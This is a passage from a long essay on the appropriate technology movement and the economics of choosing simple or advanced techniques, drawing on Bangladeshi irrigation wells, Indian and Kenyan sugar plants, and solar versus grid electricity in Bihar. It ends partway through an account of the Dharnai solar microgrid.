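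Friedkin and colleagues still found about 180,000 hand wells in use, more than the project had sold a year earlier, so the count probably includes wells from UNICEF and private sellers. Farmers used most of the wells for a third crop they would not otherwise have planted. A second-hand market had also developed, and the poorest farmers, whom the credit scheme had failed to reach, were buying wells there.

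Subsidies may even have raised the price for those farmers. The government taxed steel pipe sold in shops at almost 100 per cent, but the programmes sold it tax-free. A landowner with good connections could therefore buy a well from a programme and resell it to a poorer neighbour at close to the shop price. Biggs and Griffith thought this quite probable but had no direct evidence of how often it happened. The programmes' cheap wells may also have discouraged private manufacturers from entering the market.

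The summary of the World Bank's *Bangladesh - Hand Tubewells Project* stated that the third programme "faces no major risks" and would bring irrigation to about 135,000 farm families. The plan also included $200,000 for local agencies to do research that might have improved on a pump not designed for irrigation, but the government cut this funding during a budget crisis.

Foreign engineers at a charity in northern Bangladesh, the Rangpur and Dinajpur Rehabilitation Services, developed a better-suited well. It was mostly bamboo and used about $15 of materials, and the engineers trained village artisans to build it. The charity had sold 21,000 by August 1984. By then it had stopped subsidising the materials, although it still paid part of the artisan's $3 installation fee. A large donor would have found this hard to copy, because there was nothing to import. A USAID official gave that as a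 reason for not repeating the agency's own hand-well project, which had lost years waiting for imported iron.

### Why large projects suited the agencies

Judith Tendler, who had worked for USAID in Brazil, argued in *Inside Foreign Aid* (1975) that aid agencies treated the amount of money they committed as their main product. They often had more money than suitable projects, so they found large projects attractive for their size. They also preferred to pay for imports rather than local wages and materials, which encouraged borrowers to propose designs that needed a lot of imported equipment.

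*Aid To Developing Countries* (1987), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports much the same from interviews with aid officials. USAID had to commit large sums every year or lose them. At the World Bank, the pressure came from borrowing governments and from other lenders who shared the cost of projects. Officials naturally put goals with deadlines ahead of whether a project would still be working in ten years, when someone else would usually be in charge.

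Suppose an official has $10 million to commit before the end of the year. At $70 each, that would pay for about 140,000 hand wells, but someone would have to find a buyer for each one and often arrange a loan. A few contracts for drilling rigs and diesel engines would use up the same money with far less work.

Tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor's country, also ruled out anything a village could make for itself, but it gave manufacturers in the donor's country a reason to support the aid budget. This partly explains why donors supported the iron hand pump. Biggs and Griffith argue that donors could support it, but not the *dhone*, because the pump used imported raw materials and came from urban factories whose output donors could monitor.

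USAID limited its staff to keep overheads down, so each officer ran several projects and spent little time at any site. Officers tended to hire consultants they had used before, who would finish on time. The officers would have struggled to supervise hundreds of village artisans, even if they had wanted to.

Engineers' preferences also mattered, though these are harder to document. Biggs and Griffith suspected that engineers found wood and bamboo devices too crude to take seriously. Louis Wells, in the same 1975 volume as Thomas, similarly found that many factory managers in Indonesia chose more automated machinery than low wages justified, especially if they had little competition. He called this type of manager "engineering man". Aid agencies also have no competitor to undercut them when they buy the wrong machine. James (1995), in *Foreign Aid and the Bureaucratic Choice of Techniques*,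 singled out donors because they had financed so much of the public investment in most sub-Saharan African countries. Where that was so, the habits of a few aid offices could affect the equipment of a whole public sector.

Since the users were not paying customers, agencies relied on evaluation reports to judge whether projects had worked. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the reports were a poor guide. USAID often measured success by counts such as visits by farm advisers or tree seedlings handed out, and rarely went back to see what had lasted. Negative evaluations "tend to disappear", and agencies repeated some of their mistakes, as the World Bank did with livestock projects in Africa.

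The office investigated whether projects suited the local environment, not whether they were too large. It relied mostly on interviews, and it thought conditions in the developing countries themselves were generally a stronger cause of bad choices. But its account agrees with what Tendler described twelve years earlier and with the history of the Bangladeshi wells.

The lack of paying customers had the opposite result for appropriate technology groups that depended on small grants. They had to convince donors that a device was worth developing, but did not have to convince farmers to buy it. They could meet their obligations by building a prototype, running a trial and writing a report. This probably allowed work on the wheeled tool carrier to continue for so long.

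### Prices, credit and markets

Stewart, who thought that general policies mattered more than either kind of project, grouped the influences on a farm's or firm's choice of technology under four headings:

- **Objectives**: what the decision-maker wants, such as profit, family income or jobs.
- **Resources**: the labour, materials, equipment and credit available, and their prices after taxes and subsidies.
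- **Markets**: the size of the market, and whether the customers are rich or poor, local or foreign.
- **Technology**: which techniques exist, and which of them the decision-maker knows about.

In Bangladesh, resources were probably the most important of the four. The government subsidised motorised pumps, their fuel and the loans to buy them, and often did not make farmers repay the loans, but it taxed the pipe for hand wells. Biggs and Griffith estimated that abolishing this tax would double the depth to which a hand well was worth sinking, and more than double the area where farmers could use one.

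Officials' objectives also mattered, since the Agricultural Development Corporation had built its work around engines. So did technology, because almost nobody researched manual irrigation. The *dhone* could lift water only four feet, and a version that could lift it eight feet might have more than doubled the area it could serve. The size of the rice market seems less important here, because farmers could sell the same crop however they watered it.

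Events after 1981 complicate part of this argument. Biggs and Griffith wrote that cutting the subsidies for motorised irrigation would certainly help manual methods to spread. But the government had already cut many of them sharply and begun selling its pumps instead of renting them out, and demand for engines remained strong. Richer farmers took out bank loans, bought diesel pumps and sold water to their neighbours. This suggests that many farmers who could get a loan wanted an engine, although subsidised fuel and a tax on pipe for hand wells still favoured engines. The best-selling machine was the shallow tubewell, which watered about ten acres. Farmers who did their own buying therefore chose something between the hand pump and the 80-acre deep wells that agencies had favoured.

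General policies also had supporters who would resist changing them. Importers, contractors, larger farmers and several government departments all gained from motorised irrigation. Stewart recognised this and asked the contributors to her book to examine who stood to gain from each policy. The same people could block both better projects and better tax or credit policies, so pursuing policy reform instead of projects might not avoid their opposition.

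### When the political support ended

The American side of the movement lost its funding first. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the government closed the Community Services Administration, which had paid for the National Center for Appropriate Technology, and the Department of Energy's small grants ended. In California, George Deukmejian succeeded Jerry Brown as governor in 1983 and closed the state's Office of Appropriate Technology. The National Center survived on other work, including an advice service on sustainable farming.

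The overseas organisations lasted longer. Congress funded Appropriate Technology International into the 1990s. After losing that funding, the organisation renamed itself EnterpriseWorks, merged with VITA in 2005, and later became part of the charity Relief International. The two European bodies, GATE and TOOL, closed.

Three writers gave political explanations for the movement's weakness. David Dickson argued in *Alternative Technology and the Politics of Technical Change* (1974) that a society's tools reflect and strengthen its distribution of power, so alternative tools would not spread far unless politics changed too. Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), criticised the American activists for hoping that good tools would win people over by example and for avoiding a direct contest with those in power. Carroll Pursell, in *The Rise and Fall of the Appropriate Technology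 Movement in the United States* (1993), blamed established interests such as agribusiness and the electricity companies, and a culture that associated large, powerful machines with masculinity. Polak gave a commercial explanation instead, arguing that the designers had ignored what poor customers could pay.

The funding cuts are a much better explanation for why organisations closed than for why so few people used the tools. Stewart reported the disappointing results in 1987, when Appropriate Technology International still had public funding. Few of the Americans in Greene's survey had heard of the movement in 1978, when funding was growing. The tool carrier had decades of support, so Polak's explanation is more convincing in that case.

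But Polak's explanation does not fit Bangladesh's hand-pumped wells, which were cheap, made locally, and so popular that people stole them. A tax, banks that avoided small loans, and an official body that preferred engines held them back. These are political obstacles of the kind Dickson described, although diesel pumps would have been strong competitors even without them.

The American solar heating business fits both accounts. Politicians let the federal tax credits for home solar equipment expire at the end of 1985, as Winner or Pursell might have expected. Oil prices collapsed a few months later, and much of the industry went under. But too few households wanted the heaters at full price, which is the point Polak made about tools for poor countries.

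Paying customers would have made the organisations less dependent on the next election, but they might not have been enough to spread a design. The bamboo well kept selling after its materials subsidy ended, yet by 1984 it had still not spread to the neighbouring districts, where the charity had trained no artisans to make it.

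## When is a less capable technique cheaper to use?

The tax on steel pipe held back Bangladesh's hand-pumped wells by making a cheap device more expensive. The cost of a technique also depends on how much labour and equipment it needs, and on the price of each. Economists have argued since the 1950s about when these costs favour the simpler method. Their work supports some of the movement's claims, but not a general preference for simple tools.

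### Wages and capital charges

Leaving materials aside, the cost of making one unit of a product is:

unit cost = (wage × labour) + (capital charge × capital)

The capital charge is the cost of using one unit of capital, mainly interest and wear. In the invented example below, a simple technique needs 10 units of labour and 2 of capital, while an advanced one needs 2 of labour and 10 of capital. The last row shows the advanced technique after improvements have halved its need for both labour and capital. The wage is 1 throughout.

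| Technique | Labour | Capital | Unit cost if the capital charge is 4 | Unit cost if it is 2 | Unit cost if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Advanced | 2 | 10 | 42 | 22 | 7 |
| Improved advanced | 1 | 5 | 21 | 11 | 3.5 |

If the wage is *w* and the capital charge is *r*, the simple technique costs 10*w* + 2*r* and the original advanced one costs 2*w* + 10*r*, so the simple technique is cheaper whenever the wage is below the capital charge. The improved version, which uses half as much labour and capital, costs *w* + 5*r*, so the simple technique is cheaper only when the wage is below a third of the capital charge. That limit falls to a seventh if the advanced technique improves threefold, and to a nineteenth if it improves fourfold.

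Beyond a fivefold improvement, the simple technique needs more capital as well as more labour. Economists call a technique dominated when it needs more of every input than some alternative. A dominated technique is never cheaper, however low wages fall. The hand process in the earlier village example was dominated from the start, because it needed five times the labour and twice the equipment for the same output.

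In this case, the simple technique loses its advantage only because engineers elsewhere improve the competing technique. This is part of what happened to small-scale sugar-making in Ghana.

The cost of capital also varies within a country. A farmer who borrows from a moneylender pays far more for capital than a factory with a bank loan, so the farmer may be right to choose a tool that the factory would reject. Leaving equipment idle also raises the capital cost of each unit it makes. Running the large egg-tray machine for only the one month in twelve that Zambia needed it would have tied up twelve times as much capital per tray as running it at full capacity.

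### Small sugar plants in India and Kenya

In a chapter of Stewart's 1987 book, Raphael Kaplinsky compared two ways of making sugar. The comparison is unusually useful because both kinds of plant were already operating commercially in India and Kenya, so he did not have to rely on designers' forecasts.

Sugar makers crush cane, clean the juice and boil off the water until crystals form. Heat turns some of the sugar into a form that will not crystallise and stays in the molasses, so a hotter boil yields less sugar. Large mills use vacuum pans, which boil the juice at a lower temperature. This equipment is expensive and works best on a large scale, which by the early 1970s meant around 5,000 tons of cane a day. Small plants boil the juice in open pans and usually crush about 100 tons a day.

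In northern India, the large mills turned about 9.5 per cent of the cane's weight into crystal sugar, and the small plants about 7.2 per cent. A small plant therefore needed roughly a third more cane for each ton of sugar, and its profits were marginal at best. Between 1978 and 1982, engineers improved the crushing and boiling stages and raised the small plants' sugar yield to 8.1 per cent, which cut the extra cane to about 17 per cent. M. K. Garg, at an appropriate technology association financed by the state government of Uttar Pradesh, did much of this work.

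Kaplinsky estimated what each country would have needed to make all its sugar for 1980–81 with a single type of plant. The open-pan plants in the table are improved ones that crush 200 tons a day, and the last column shows investment per job.

| | Plants | Investment (£ million) | Jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, vacuum-pan mills | 327 | 1,576 | 284,490 | £5,500 |
| India, open-pan plants | 2,682 | 1,114 | 836,784 | £1,300 |
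| Kenya, vacuum-pan mills | 2.6 | 362 | 4,420 | £82,000 |
| Kenya, open-pan plants | 81 | 98 | 25,920 | £3,800 |

The small plants would have provided almost three times as many jobs as the large mills for 71 per cent of the investment in India, and nearly six times as many for 27 per cent in Kenya. The gap was wider in Kenya partly because its large mills were much bigger than India's and used imported machinery. A vacuum-pan plant cost more than nine times as much in Kenya as a plant of similar size in India, while an open-pan plant, which Kenyan firms could mostly build themselves, cost about four times as much.

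More jobs for less capital would not help if the sugar cost too much, so Kaplinsky also estimated the cost per ton. He valued the large mills' machinery both at its original price and at its replacement cost.

| Cost per ton of sugar | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Open-pan plant, at replacement cost | £201 | £190 |
| Vacuum-pan mill, at replacement cost | £238 | £287 |
| Vacuum-pan mill, at original cost | £196 | £193 |

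Replacement cost is the right basis for deciding what to build next, and on that basis the small plants were cheaper in both countries. Indian customers paid about 10 per cent less for open-pan sugar, which was slightly discoloured and had uneven crystals. Taking 10 per cent off the large mills' £238 gives £214, so the small plants would still have had a narrow advantage. Kenyan customers treated the two kinds of sugar as the same.

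Even so, open-pan plants made only about 30 per cent of India's sugar and 1.7 per cent of Kenya's. Government pricing explains much of this. Both governments based official sugar prices on the original cost of the large mills' machinery, which left the owners of small plants almost no profit. These prices were also too low to pay for a new large mill, but the governments made up the difference in other ways.

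In 1982, India's older vacuum-pan mills had to sell 65 per cent of their output to the government at about 45 per cent of the wholesale price, so on average they received about 64 per cent of the open-market value of their sugar. The rule protected open-pan plants, which were exempt from it and also paid a lower excise duty. But new and expanded vacuum-pan mills were exempt from much of the rule for up to eight years and qualified for cheap loans, so a new vacuum-pan mill probably had the advantage over a new, smaller open-pan plant.

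In Kenya, the state owned most of the large sugar mills and let them run at a loss. Mumias, the best of them, lost money in the early 1980s even though its accounts valued its machinery at £37 million, far below the replacement cost of about £120 million. Small plants had to cover the full cost of their equipment. Many senior officials and politicians also owned cane land that the large mills farmed for them under contract. Foreign lenders tied their loans to machinery from their own countries.

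Kaplinsky reports that another economist, D. Forsyth, reached the opposite conclusion in 1977. Forsyth valued labour and capital at shadow prices, found that medium and large vacuum-pan mills were justified, and called the case for labour-intensive sugar "clearly misleading". Forsyth wrote before improvements at Garg's plants let them recover more sugar, so both findings could be right if those improvements changed the result. Kaplinsky's investment figures also rest partly on estimates from machinery suppliers and consultants, and Schumacher's group had published his earlier book on the subject. A modest change in the figures could reverse his result for India, but his result for Kenya leaves more room for error.

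Some of the small plants' advantage came from poor working conditions. In India, their workers did twelve-hour shifts all season with no regular day off, while the large mills ran three shifts a day and a six-day week. The improvements in sugar making that made the small plants competitive also reduced employment, because they ended the job of drying crushed cane for fuel. In northern India, this displaced about a fifth of the labour force and eliminated the only directly productive work that women had done in the plants.

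### Idle workers and slow growth

Low wages favour labour-intensive methods only if such methods exist. *Further Considerations of Fixed-Coefficient Models* (Eckaus, 1954) examines economies in which firms know only a few processes, each using labour and capital in fixed proportions. In such economies, some workers may stay unemployed however low a wage they would accept.

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and 440 units of capital, and its firms know only the original advanced technique from the example above. Each unit of output takes 10 units of capital and two workers, so the firms can make 44 units and employ 88 people. Lower wages would not create jobs for the other 912, because adding workers without adding capital would not increase output. Eckaus called this unemployment "technological", to distinguish it from unemployment caused by too little demand.

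Eckaus also pointed out that a new process could remove this unemployment if it used enough labour. If the same country also has the simple technique, it can make 95 units that way and 25 the advanced way. This uses every worker and all the capital, and raises output from 44 to 120. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for intermediate technology. Eckaus offered only the theory and left later research to find out how often real economies were in this position.

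His premise now has some support. In a talk for the International Economic Association, Verhoogen (2022) said that a sector typically has only a few techniques, each with roughly fixed proportions. He also said that the choice of technique is often tied to the choice of product, because better products tend to require newer and more capital-intensive methods. Indian sugar fits this description. A firm that wants to export, or to sell to richer customers, may therefore have less choice than a cost comparison suggests.

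Suppose again that the advanced technique improves and comes to need half as much labour and capital. Competitive firms can still employ everyone, and output rises to 145, but only if the wage falls by a quarter so that the simple technique can compete. The owners of capital then receive more than the whole gain. If the wage cannot fall, firms abandon the simple technique, employment drops back to 88, and output falls to 88, below the 120 the country produced before the improvement.

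Amartya Sen, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, took up the effect on growth in the 1950s, when India was planning its economy. His book *Choice of Techniques* came out in 1960. Amiya Kumar Bagchi, an economic historian, describes its starting point as a rule that planners should choose the technique with the largest surplus, so as to make the economy grow as fast as possible. The surplus is what remains of output after wages, and it is available for investment. Here is an invented comparison of two ways to spend £1,000 on equipment:

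| | Simple technique | Advanced technique |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 2 |
| Output a year | £550 | £250 |
| Wages, at £50 a worker | £500 | £100 |
| Surplus | £50 | £150 |

The simple technique initially provides five times as many jobs and more than twice the output. But if workers spend all their wages and firms reinvest all their surplus in more of the same equipment, the simple industry grows by 5 per cent a year and the advanced one by 15 per cent. The advanced industry produces more from the ninth year and employs more people from the eighteenth. This is a stronger argument against Schumacher than Kaldor's because it can hold even where small workplaces produce more per pound of capital.

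It also depends on the strong assumptions that wages and techniques stay the same for eighteen years and that owners invest their profits rather than spend them or send them abroad. Sen adjusted the rule for foreign trade and for techniques that change over time. He warned that prices in an unequal society reflect what the rich can pay, so a total measured in those prices is a poor measure of how useful the goods are. In a later introduction to the book, he argued that the conflict between jobs and growth arises because poor countries save too little. A government that can raise saving through taxes therefore has much less reason to choose machinery that keeps the wage bill down.

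One technique Sen considered was the Ambar Charkha, an improved hand-spinning machine that the Indian government was promoting to create village jobs. According to Bagchi, Sen thought planners should accept market prices and costs where changing them would put too high a burden on the budget or on society. If mill yarn is cheaper than hand-spun yarn, someone has to cover the difference for as long as the hand spinners keep working. The subsidy may be worth paying for the jobs, but the same money could have provided jobs elsewhere.

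### Does simple technology keep people poor?

Arghiri Emmanuel, a Marxist economist, objected to fitting technology to poor countries. In *Myths of Development versus Myths of Underdevelopment*, he dismissed as "a gratuitous assertion" the common claim that such countries suffer from imported technology that saves too much labour. In a later book, published in English as *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?*, he argued that technology designed for poor countries would be inferior and would help to keep them poor.

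The unit-cost formula partly supports this charge. A labour-intensive technique is cheap because wages are low, and a country becomes richer largely by producing more per worker. If its engineers and investors concentrate on methods that are profitable only at low wages, they may neglect the ones that would allow wages to rise. In the example with 1,000 workers, once the rival technique improved, the simple one remained competitive only because wages fell.

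But the low wages in that example came from a shortage of capital, and taking away the simple technique would have left 912 people without work. Emmanuel's argument is more persuasive about a country's long-term direction than about what it should do in the meantime. It would apply best if choosing simple equipment today made it harder to adopt better equipment later, for instance because the simple industry left too little surplus to invest.

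Daniel Théry (1983), in *Mimétisme ou pluralisme de technologies plus appropriées (réplique à A. Emmanuel)*, replied to Emmanuel that the alternative to imitating rich countries was a variety of more appropriate technologies. Kaplinsky, looking back on his career, recalled that critics had accused the movement of confining poor countries to "servitude and poverty". He called it an untested assertion that these countries had to choose between inefficient technologies and unsuitable imported ones, and much of the research at the time set out to examine it. His own sugar study suggests there were other options, since the open-pan plants recovered more sugar after 1978 without turning into large mills.

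Willoughby defended appropriate technology more generally, as a method of fitting tools to their circumstances rather than a fixed set of small devices. The tools have to change when circumstances do, so nobody who follows the method would keep a country on hand tools once its wages had risen. This answers Emmanuel in principle, but the movement's organisations mostly promoted particular devices, and many lacked the money or staff to keep improving a design after publishing it.

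### Research for rich countries' conditions

The argument so far has taken the available techniques as given, but economists have more recently asked why those techniques were developed and not others. Companies do most of their research where profits are largest, so they usually design for rich countries' workers, prices and climates. The most advanced technology may therefore be less useful in a poor country, even if it is free there.

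*Productivity Differences* (Acemoglu and Zilibotti, 2001) makes this argument about skills. Firms in rich countries have many skilled workers, so inventors design equipment for skilled workers to run. In a country with few skilled workers, less skilled people have to do the same tasks and produce less. In the paper's model, this mismatch can cause large differences in output per worker even when every country has equal access to new technology, with no trade barriers, patents or secrecy.

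One example is an American company that arranged for two foreign partners, Komatsu in Japan and Kirloskar in India, to make the same truck engine. The Japanese plant soon matched American costs and quality. The Indian plant's engines were of low quality and cost about four times as much as the American ones, apparently because its workers lacked the technical skill to convert the designs and specifications. Comparing two factories cannot separate the effect of skills from that of other differences between Japan and India, but it illustrates how a lack of skills can make a technique more expensive to use.

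Measuring how well a technology suits a place was harder. In Harvard's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, Jacob Moscona explained that economists had discussed inappropriate technology since the 1960s without knowing how much it mattered, partly because they had no such measure. He and Karthik Sastry based one on crop pests and diseases. A seed that resists an American insect is less useful in a country where a different insect eats the crop, and biologists have recorded where each pest lives.

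Inventors pay most attention to the pests around them. Verhoogen showed a chart from the 2021 version of a study by Moscona and Sastry, in which pests and diseases found in a country had an average of 1.7 local patents each, and those not found there had 0.1. The latest version, *Inappropriate Technology* (2025), combines data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output. Where a country's pests differ from those of the leading research countries, fewer new varieties arrive and farmers produce less. Moscona and Sastry use an economic model to estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

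That is a large share for a single cause, but at least four-fifths comes from other causes, such as roads, fertiliser, education and government. It also applies only to farming, where pests vary a lot from place to place. A factory machine may lose much less of its value when it is moved to another country.

The mismatch may be growing. In another talk for the International Economic Association, Acemoglu (2022) argued that tools such as genetic modification and big data let companies aim their research more precisely at the customers they want. He also thought that American production technology had become less favourable to labour, that AI was making this worse, and that the skills gap between rich and poor countries had widened in the areas that now matter. Rodrik (2022), in *Appropriate Technology Global Innovation and Labor*, began from Schumacher's book and called for innovation worldwide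 to become more favourable to labour, which he thought would benefit rich and poor countries alike.

This work supports Schumacher's complaint that the best technology in a rich country can be a bad choice for a poor one. His argument was mostly about the cost of equipment, and the newer studies add that skills and local ecology matter too. They also weaken the reply of the Delhi and Cambridge critics, who assumed that poor countries would lose by accepting anything but the most advanced technology. In the sugar study, a smaller and cheaper technique was efficient, employed more people, and could probably have held a larger share of the market under neutral prices.

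The newer studies give much less support to the movement's usual remedy. A farmer whose crop suffers from a neglected pest needs a seed bred to resist it, and breeding one takes as much science as breeding a seed for Iowa. The resulting seed suits local conditions better and is no less capable. Similarly, equipment for less skilled workers may need more sophisticated design, so that the machine does what a trained operator would otherwise do.

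A simple technique that is cheaper to use will eventually lose its users unless somebody keeps improving it as fast as its rivals improve. The open-pan plants had Garg, a state government that paid for research, and more than fifty years of protection from imported sugar. Even then, Kaplinsky found that engineers knew which improvements the plants needed almost two decades before anyone made them.

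## What happened when a more capable alternative became available?

Small and large sugar plants made nearly the same product, so Kaplinsky could compare them on cost. But a limited product, one deliberately designed to do less than its makers or their rivals could make it do, often does less for its user too. The choice between it and a more capable product then depends on cost, on how much people value what is missing, and on whether they can get it elsewhere. In rural India during the 2010s, the electricity grid reached villages that had small solar systems, and bottled gas reached kitchens that had wood stoves. Grid electricity and bottled gas were both high-capability alternatives, meaning rival products that did more than the limited ones and that the same people could obtain.

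### Five kinds of electricity in Bihar

Bihar, in eastern India, has about 123 million people and is one of the country's poorest states. In 2012 only a quarter of its households had electricity. Many officials and donors hoped that such places would skip the grid and go straight to solar power, as they had skipped landlines for mobile phones. *The Global Electrification Frontier and Climate Change* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It followed 100 Bihar villages that the government had listed as unelectrified.

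The researchers worked with Husk Power Systems, which sold solar microgrids. Each microgrid was a 240-watt panel shared by six to nine households. A household got its own battery, two efficient bulbs, a socket for charging a phone, and 25 to 40 watts of power. The researchers randomly assigned villages to three groups. The company sold nothing in 34 villages, charged its normal price in 33, at first 200 rupees a month (about $3), and charged 100 rupees, well below cost, in the other 33. This arrangement lasted from January 2014 to May 2016. The researchers surveyed about 3,000 households in late 2013, in mid-2016 and again in May 2017.

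By 2016, microgrids' market share was 19 percentage points higher in the half-price villages than in the villages without them, and 6 points higher in the normal-price villages. A year after the discount ended, the difference had fallen by more than half in the half-price villages and by two-thirds in the normal-price villages, although the price in the latter had changed little. Customers were probably switching to other sources of power. India's prime minister and Bihar's chief minister had both promised to connect everyone to the grid, which reached 29 per cent of the villages in 2013 and 72 per cent in 2017.

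Households could choose between five sources, counting legal and illegal grid connections separately. People with illegal connections paid a middleman and got no bill. The table shows the situation in 2016, and its wattage figures are for the heaviest users of each source.

| Source | Average price (rupees a month) | Appliances plugged in (watts) | Supply between 5 and 10 pm (hours) | Villages where available |
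|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, legal | 78 | 248 | 2.1 | 53% |
| Grid, illegal | 18 | 248 | 2.1 | 53% |
| Shared diesel generator | 87 | 45 | 3.1 | 18% |
| Household's own solar panel | 91 | 56 | 4.9 | 100% |
| Solar microgrid | 164 | 57 | 5.0 | 66% |

The grid could run fans and televisions, but it was less reliable. It was off for more than half of the evening, when people most wanted light, and supplied no power on about one day in four.

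### A choice between two products

Burgess and colleagues used a discrete-choice model to estimate, from people's choices, how much they valued each source. Suppose everyone chooses between a limited product and a better one, and each person gives both a score. Part of the score reflects quality and price and is the same for everyone. The rest is personal and varies at random. Each person chooses the product with the higher score.

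If the better product's common score is *d* points higher, and the personal parts follow the distribution that economists usually assume (the Gumbel distribution, which keeps the algebra simple), the limited product's share is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^*d*)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718.

| Advantage of the better product (*d*) | Share kept by the limited product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
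| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |

The share never quite reaches zero, because a few people always have strong personal reasons to prefer the limited product. The scale of *d* depends on how much personal tastes vary, so a given difference in quality affects the share more where tastes are similar. Making the limited product cheaper reduces *d*, and a large enough discount can bring the share back to 50 per cent or more.

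The formula applies only where people can get both products. Suppose *d* is 2 and everyone without access to the better product takes the limited one. If the better product is available in 29 per cent of villages, as the grid was in 2013, the limited one has 74 per cent of all customers. At the 72 per cent coverage of 2017, its share falls to 37 per cent, even with no change in people's tastes.

The researchers' full model has six options, the five sources and no electricity. Each option's score depends on its price, its hours of supply and the household's wealth, size and education, and some households care more about price than others. The researchers needed the experiment to measure this price sensitivity because expensive sources are often better in ways that a survey misses, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Without the random prices, their estimate would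 have been only about a third as large.

However, nobody randomised the price of grid electricity, so the researchers assumed that households are equally sensitive to price whichever source they buy. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimates for the grid more dependent on the model than those for microgrids.

### How much more was the grid worth?

The share of households with any electricity rose from 27 to 64 per cent in less than four years. The grid's share went from 5 to 43 per cent. Diesel generators, the most popular source in 2013, almost disappeared, and household solar panels grew from 5 to 15 per cent.

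Burgess and colleagues measured the benefit to households as the most they would have paid for the available electricity sources, minus what they did pay. They estimated that improvements in solar power alone after 2013 would have added 138 rupees per household per year, while improvements in the grid alone would have added 719, or 5.2 times as much.

Demand for off-grid power was also more sensitive to price than demand for the legal grid. According to the model, a 10 per cent price rise would have cut household solar panels' share by about a quarter, microgrids' by nearly as much, and diesel's by about a fifth. The same rise would have cut the legal grid's share by only 7 per cent. Richer households favoured the grid more, and those with a solid roof, a common sign of wealth, were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it.

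All this was due partly to the grid's low price, as well as to what it could do. Supplying a household cost about 233 rupees a month, roughly three times the average legal payment and thirteen times the average illegal one. With both kinds of connection priced at cost, the gain from a better grid was only about 1.8 times the gain from better solar. Only 36 per cent of households would have had electricity with a better grid at full cost, compared with 50 per cent with better solar. The total gain from the grid was still larger because the richer households that could afford it valued it so highly.

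The researchers could not isolate the value of extra power, because households with the same source had nearly the same amount. Larger solar panels were available to people who bought their own, but most bought very small systems, probably because they could not afford more. A small supply did have some value. The International Growth Centre's *Rural electrification with off-grid community microgrids* reports that subscribers spent much less on kerosene in a trial in 81 villages in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. The researchers there found no effect on savings, new businesses, women's productive work or children's use of lighting to study.

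The ratio of 5.2 also deserves some caution. An earlier draft, *Demand for Electricity on the Global Electrification Frontier* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020), found that the gains from off-grid solar were nearly as large as those from the subsidised grid. Both versions used data from the same villages, so the size of the grid's advantage evidently depends a good deal on modelling choices. Both predicted that future growth would come mainly from the grid.

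In the 2026 version, halving the cost of solar after 2017 would raise the share of households with electricity from 65 to 83 per cent, but would increase the benefit to households by only 17 per cent. If the grid then reached every village and worked all evening, that benefit would more than double, and 87 per cent of households would use the grid. If poorer households also caught up with the middle of the sample, nearly all households would use it. Diesel pumps similarly later replaced foot-powered treadle pumps on many farms in Bangladesh.

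### Who paid for it?

Households gained from the new electricity partly at other people's expense. The state electricity company lost money on every customer, and most of its power came from coal. Burgess and colleagues valued the resulting climate damage using the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide.

| Rupees per household per year | 2013 | 2017 | Change |
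|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to households | 269 | 1,169 | +900 |
| Electricity company's losses | −148 | −857 | −709 |
| Climate damage | −588 | −1,094 | −506 |
| Total (rounded) | −466 | −781 | −315 |

So households were much better off, Bihar as a whole was slightly better off, and the world was worse off. This table includes the improvements in solar. By the same accounting, a better grid alone would have lowered the total by 509 rupees, and better solar alone would have raised it by 234. People preferred the option that did more harm to others, as one would expect when they do not pay for the harm.

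Bihar's own gain was 191 rupees, so the total is negative only if a ton of carbon dioxide does more than about 38 per cent of the damage the agency estimates. The emissions are also tiny in global terms. Electricity use in the United States causes about 100 times as much carbon dioxide per person as it did in these villages.

Theft makes it hard to solve this problem by charging the full cost. In the researchers' simulation of a better grid, raising only the legal price to cost cuts the share of households with legal connections from 29 to 6 per cent and raises the share with illegal connections from 9 to 29 per cent. The company loses slightly more money. Burgess and colleagues instead recommend subsidising large solar and other low-carbon plants that feed the grid, which would reduce the harm without asking households to accept a source they like less.

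### Why solar did better in Africa

Off-grid solar now powers 30 to 60 per cent of rural homes in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, which seems to contradict the results from Bihar. Burgess and colleagues therefore applied their model to surveys of 48,800 rural households in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. They assumed the same preferences as in Bihar, such as the dislike of high prices, and inferred from people's choices how good each local electricity source must have been.

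As things stood, solar was worth more to households than the grid in Ethiopia, Uganda and Mali, and about half as much as the grid in Tanzania and Kenya. Grid power was much more expensive than in Bihar and absent from many villages. The researchers then simulated every village having a grid at Bihar's prices. In Mali, Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria, households would get most of their benefit from the grid, as in Bihar. In the other four countries, the benefit would stay fairly low because people were poorer.

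The researchers conclude that differences in supply, rather than in what people want, explain solar's success in Africa. They show that scarce and expensive grid power is enough to explain it. But they carried over the preferences from Bihar instead of measuring them in Africa, and adjusted the quality of each source until the model matched the real market shares. They therefore can't rule out that African households also have different tastes. The policy they simulate would also be expensive, because Bihar's low prices relied on large subsidies.

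### The solar village of Dharnai

Dharnai, a village elsewhere in Bihar, lost its electricity supply in 1981. The environmental group Greenpeace wanted to prove that renewable energy could power rural India, and in July 2014 it opened a 100-kilowatt solar microgrid there for more than 2,400 people. In its launch statement, Greenpeace (2014) reported that the village had declared itself "energy-independent".

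Trouble started almost at once, according to Scientific American's *Coal Trumps Solar in India*, which described the village a year later. A poor family got one bulb and a phone socket, free for six months and then for 70 rupees a month. Richer families plugged in televisions and refrigerators, and the batteries ran down within hours. A schoolboy who got up at four to study found his bulb did not work. The village committee cut the supply to five hours a night, and Greenpeace put up posters asking people not to use rice cookers, irons or heaters.

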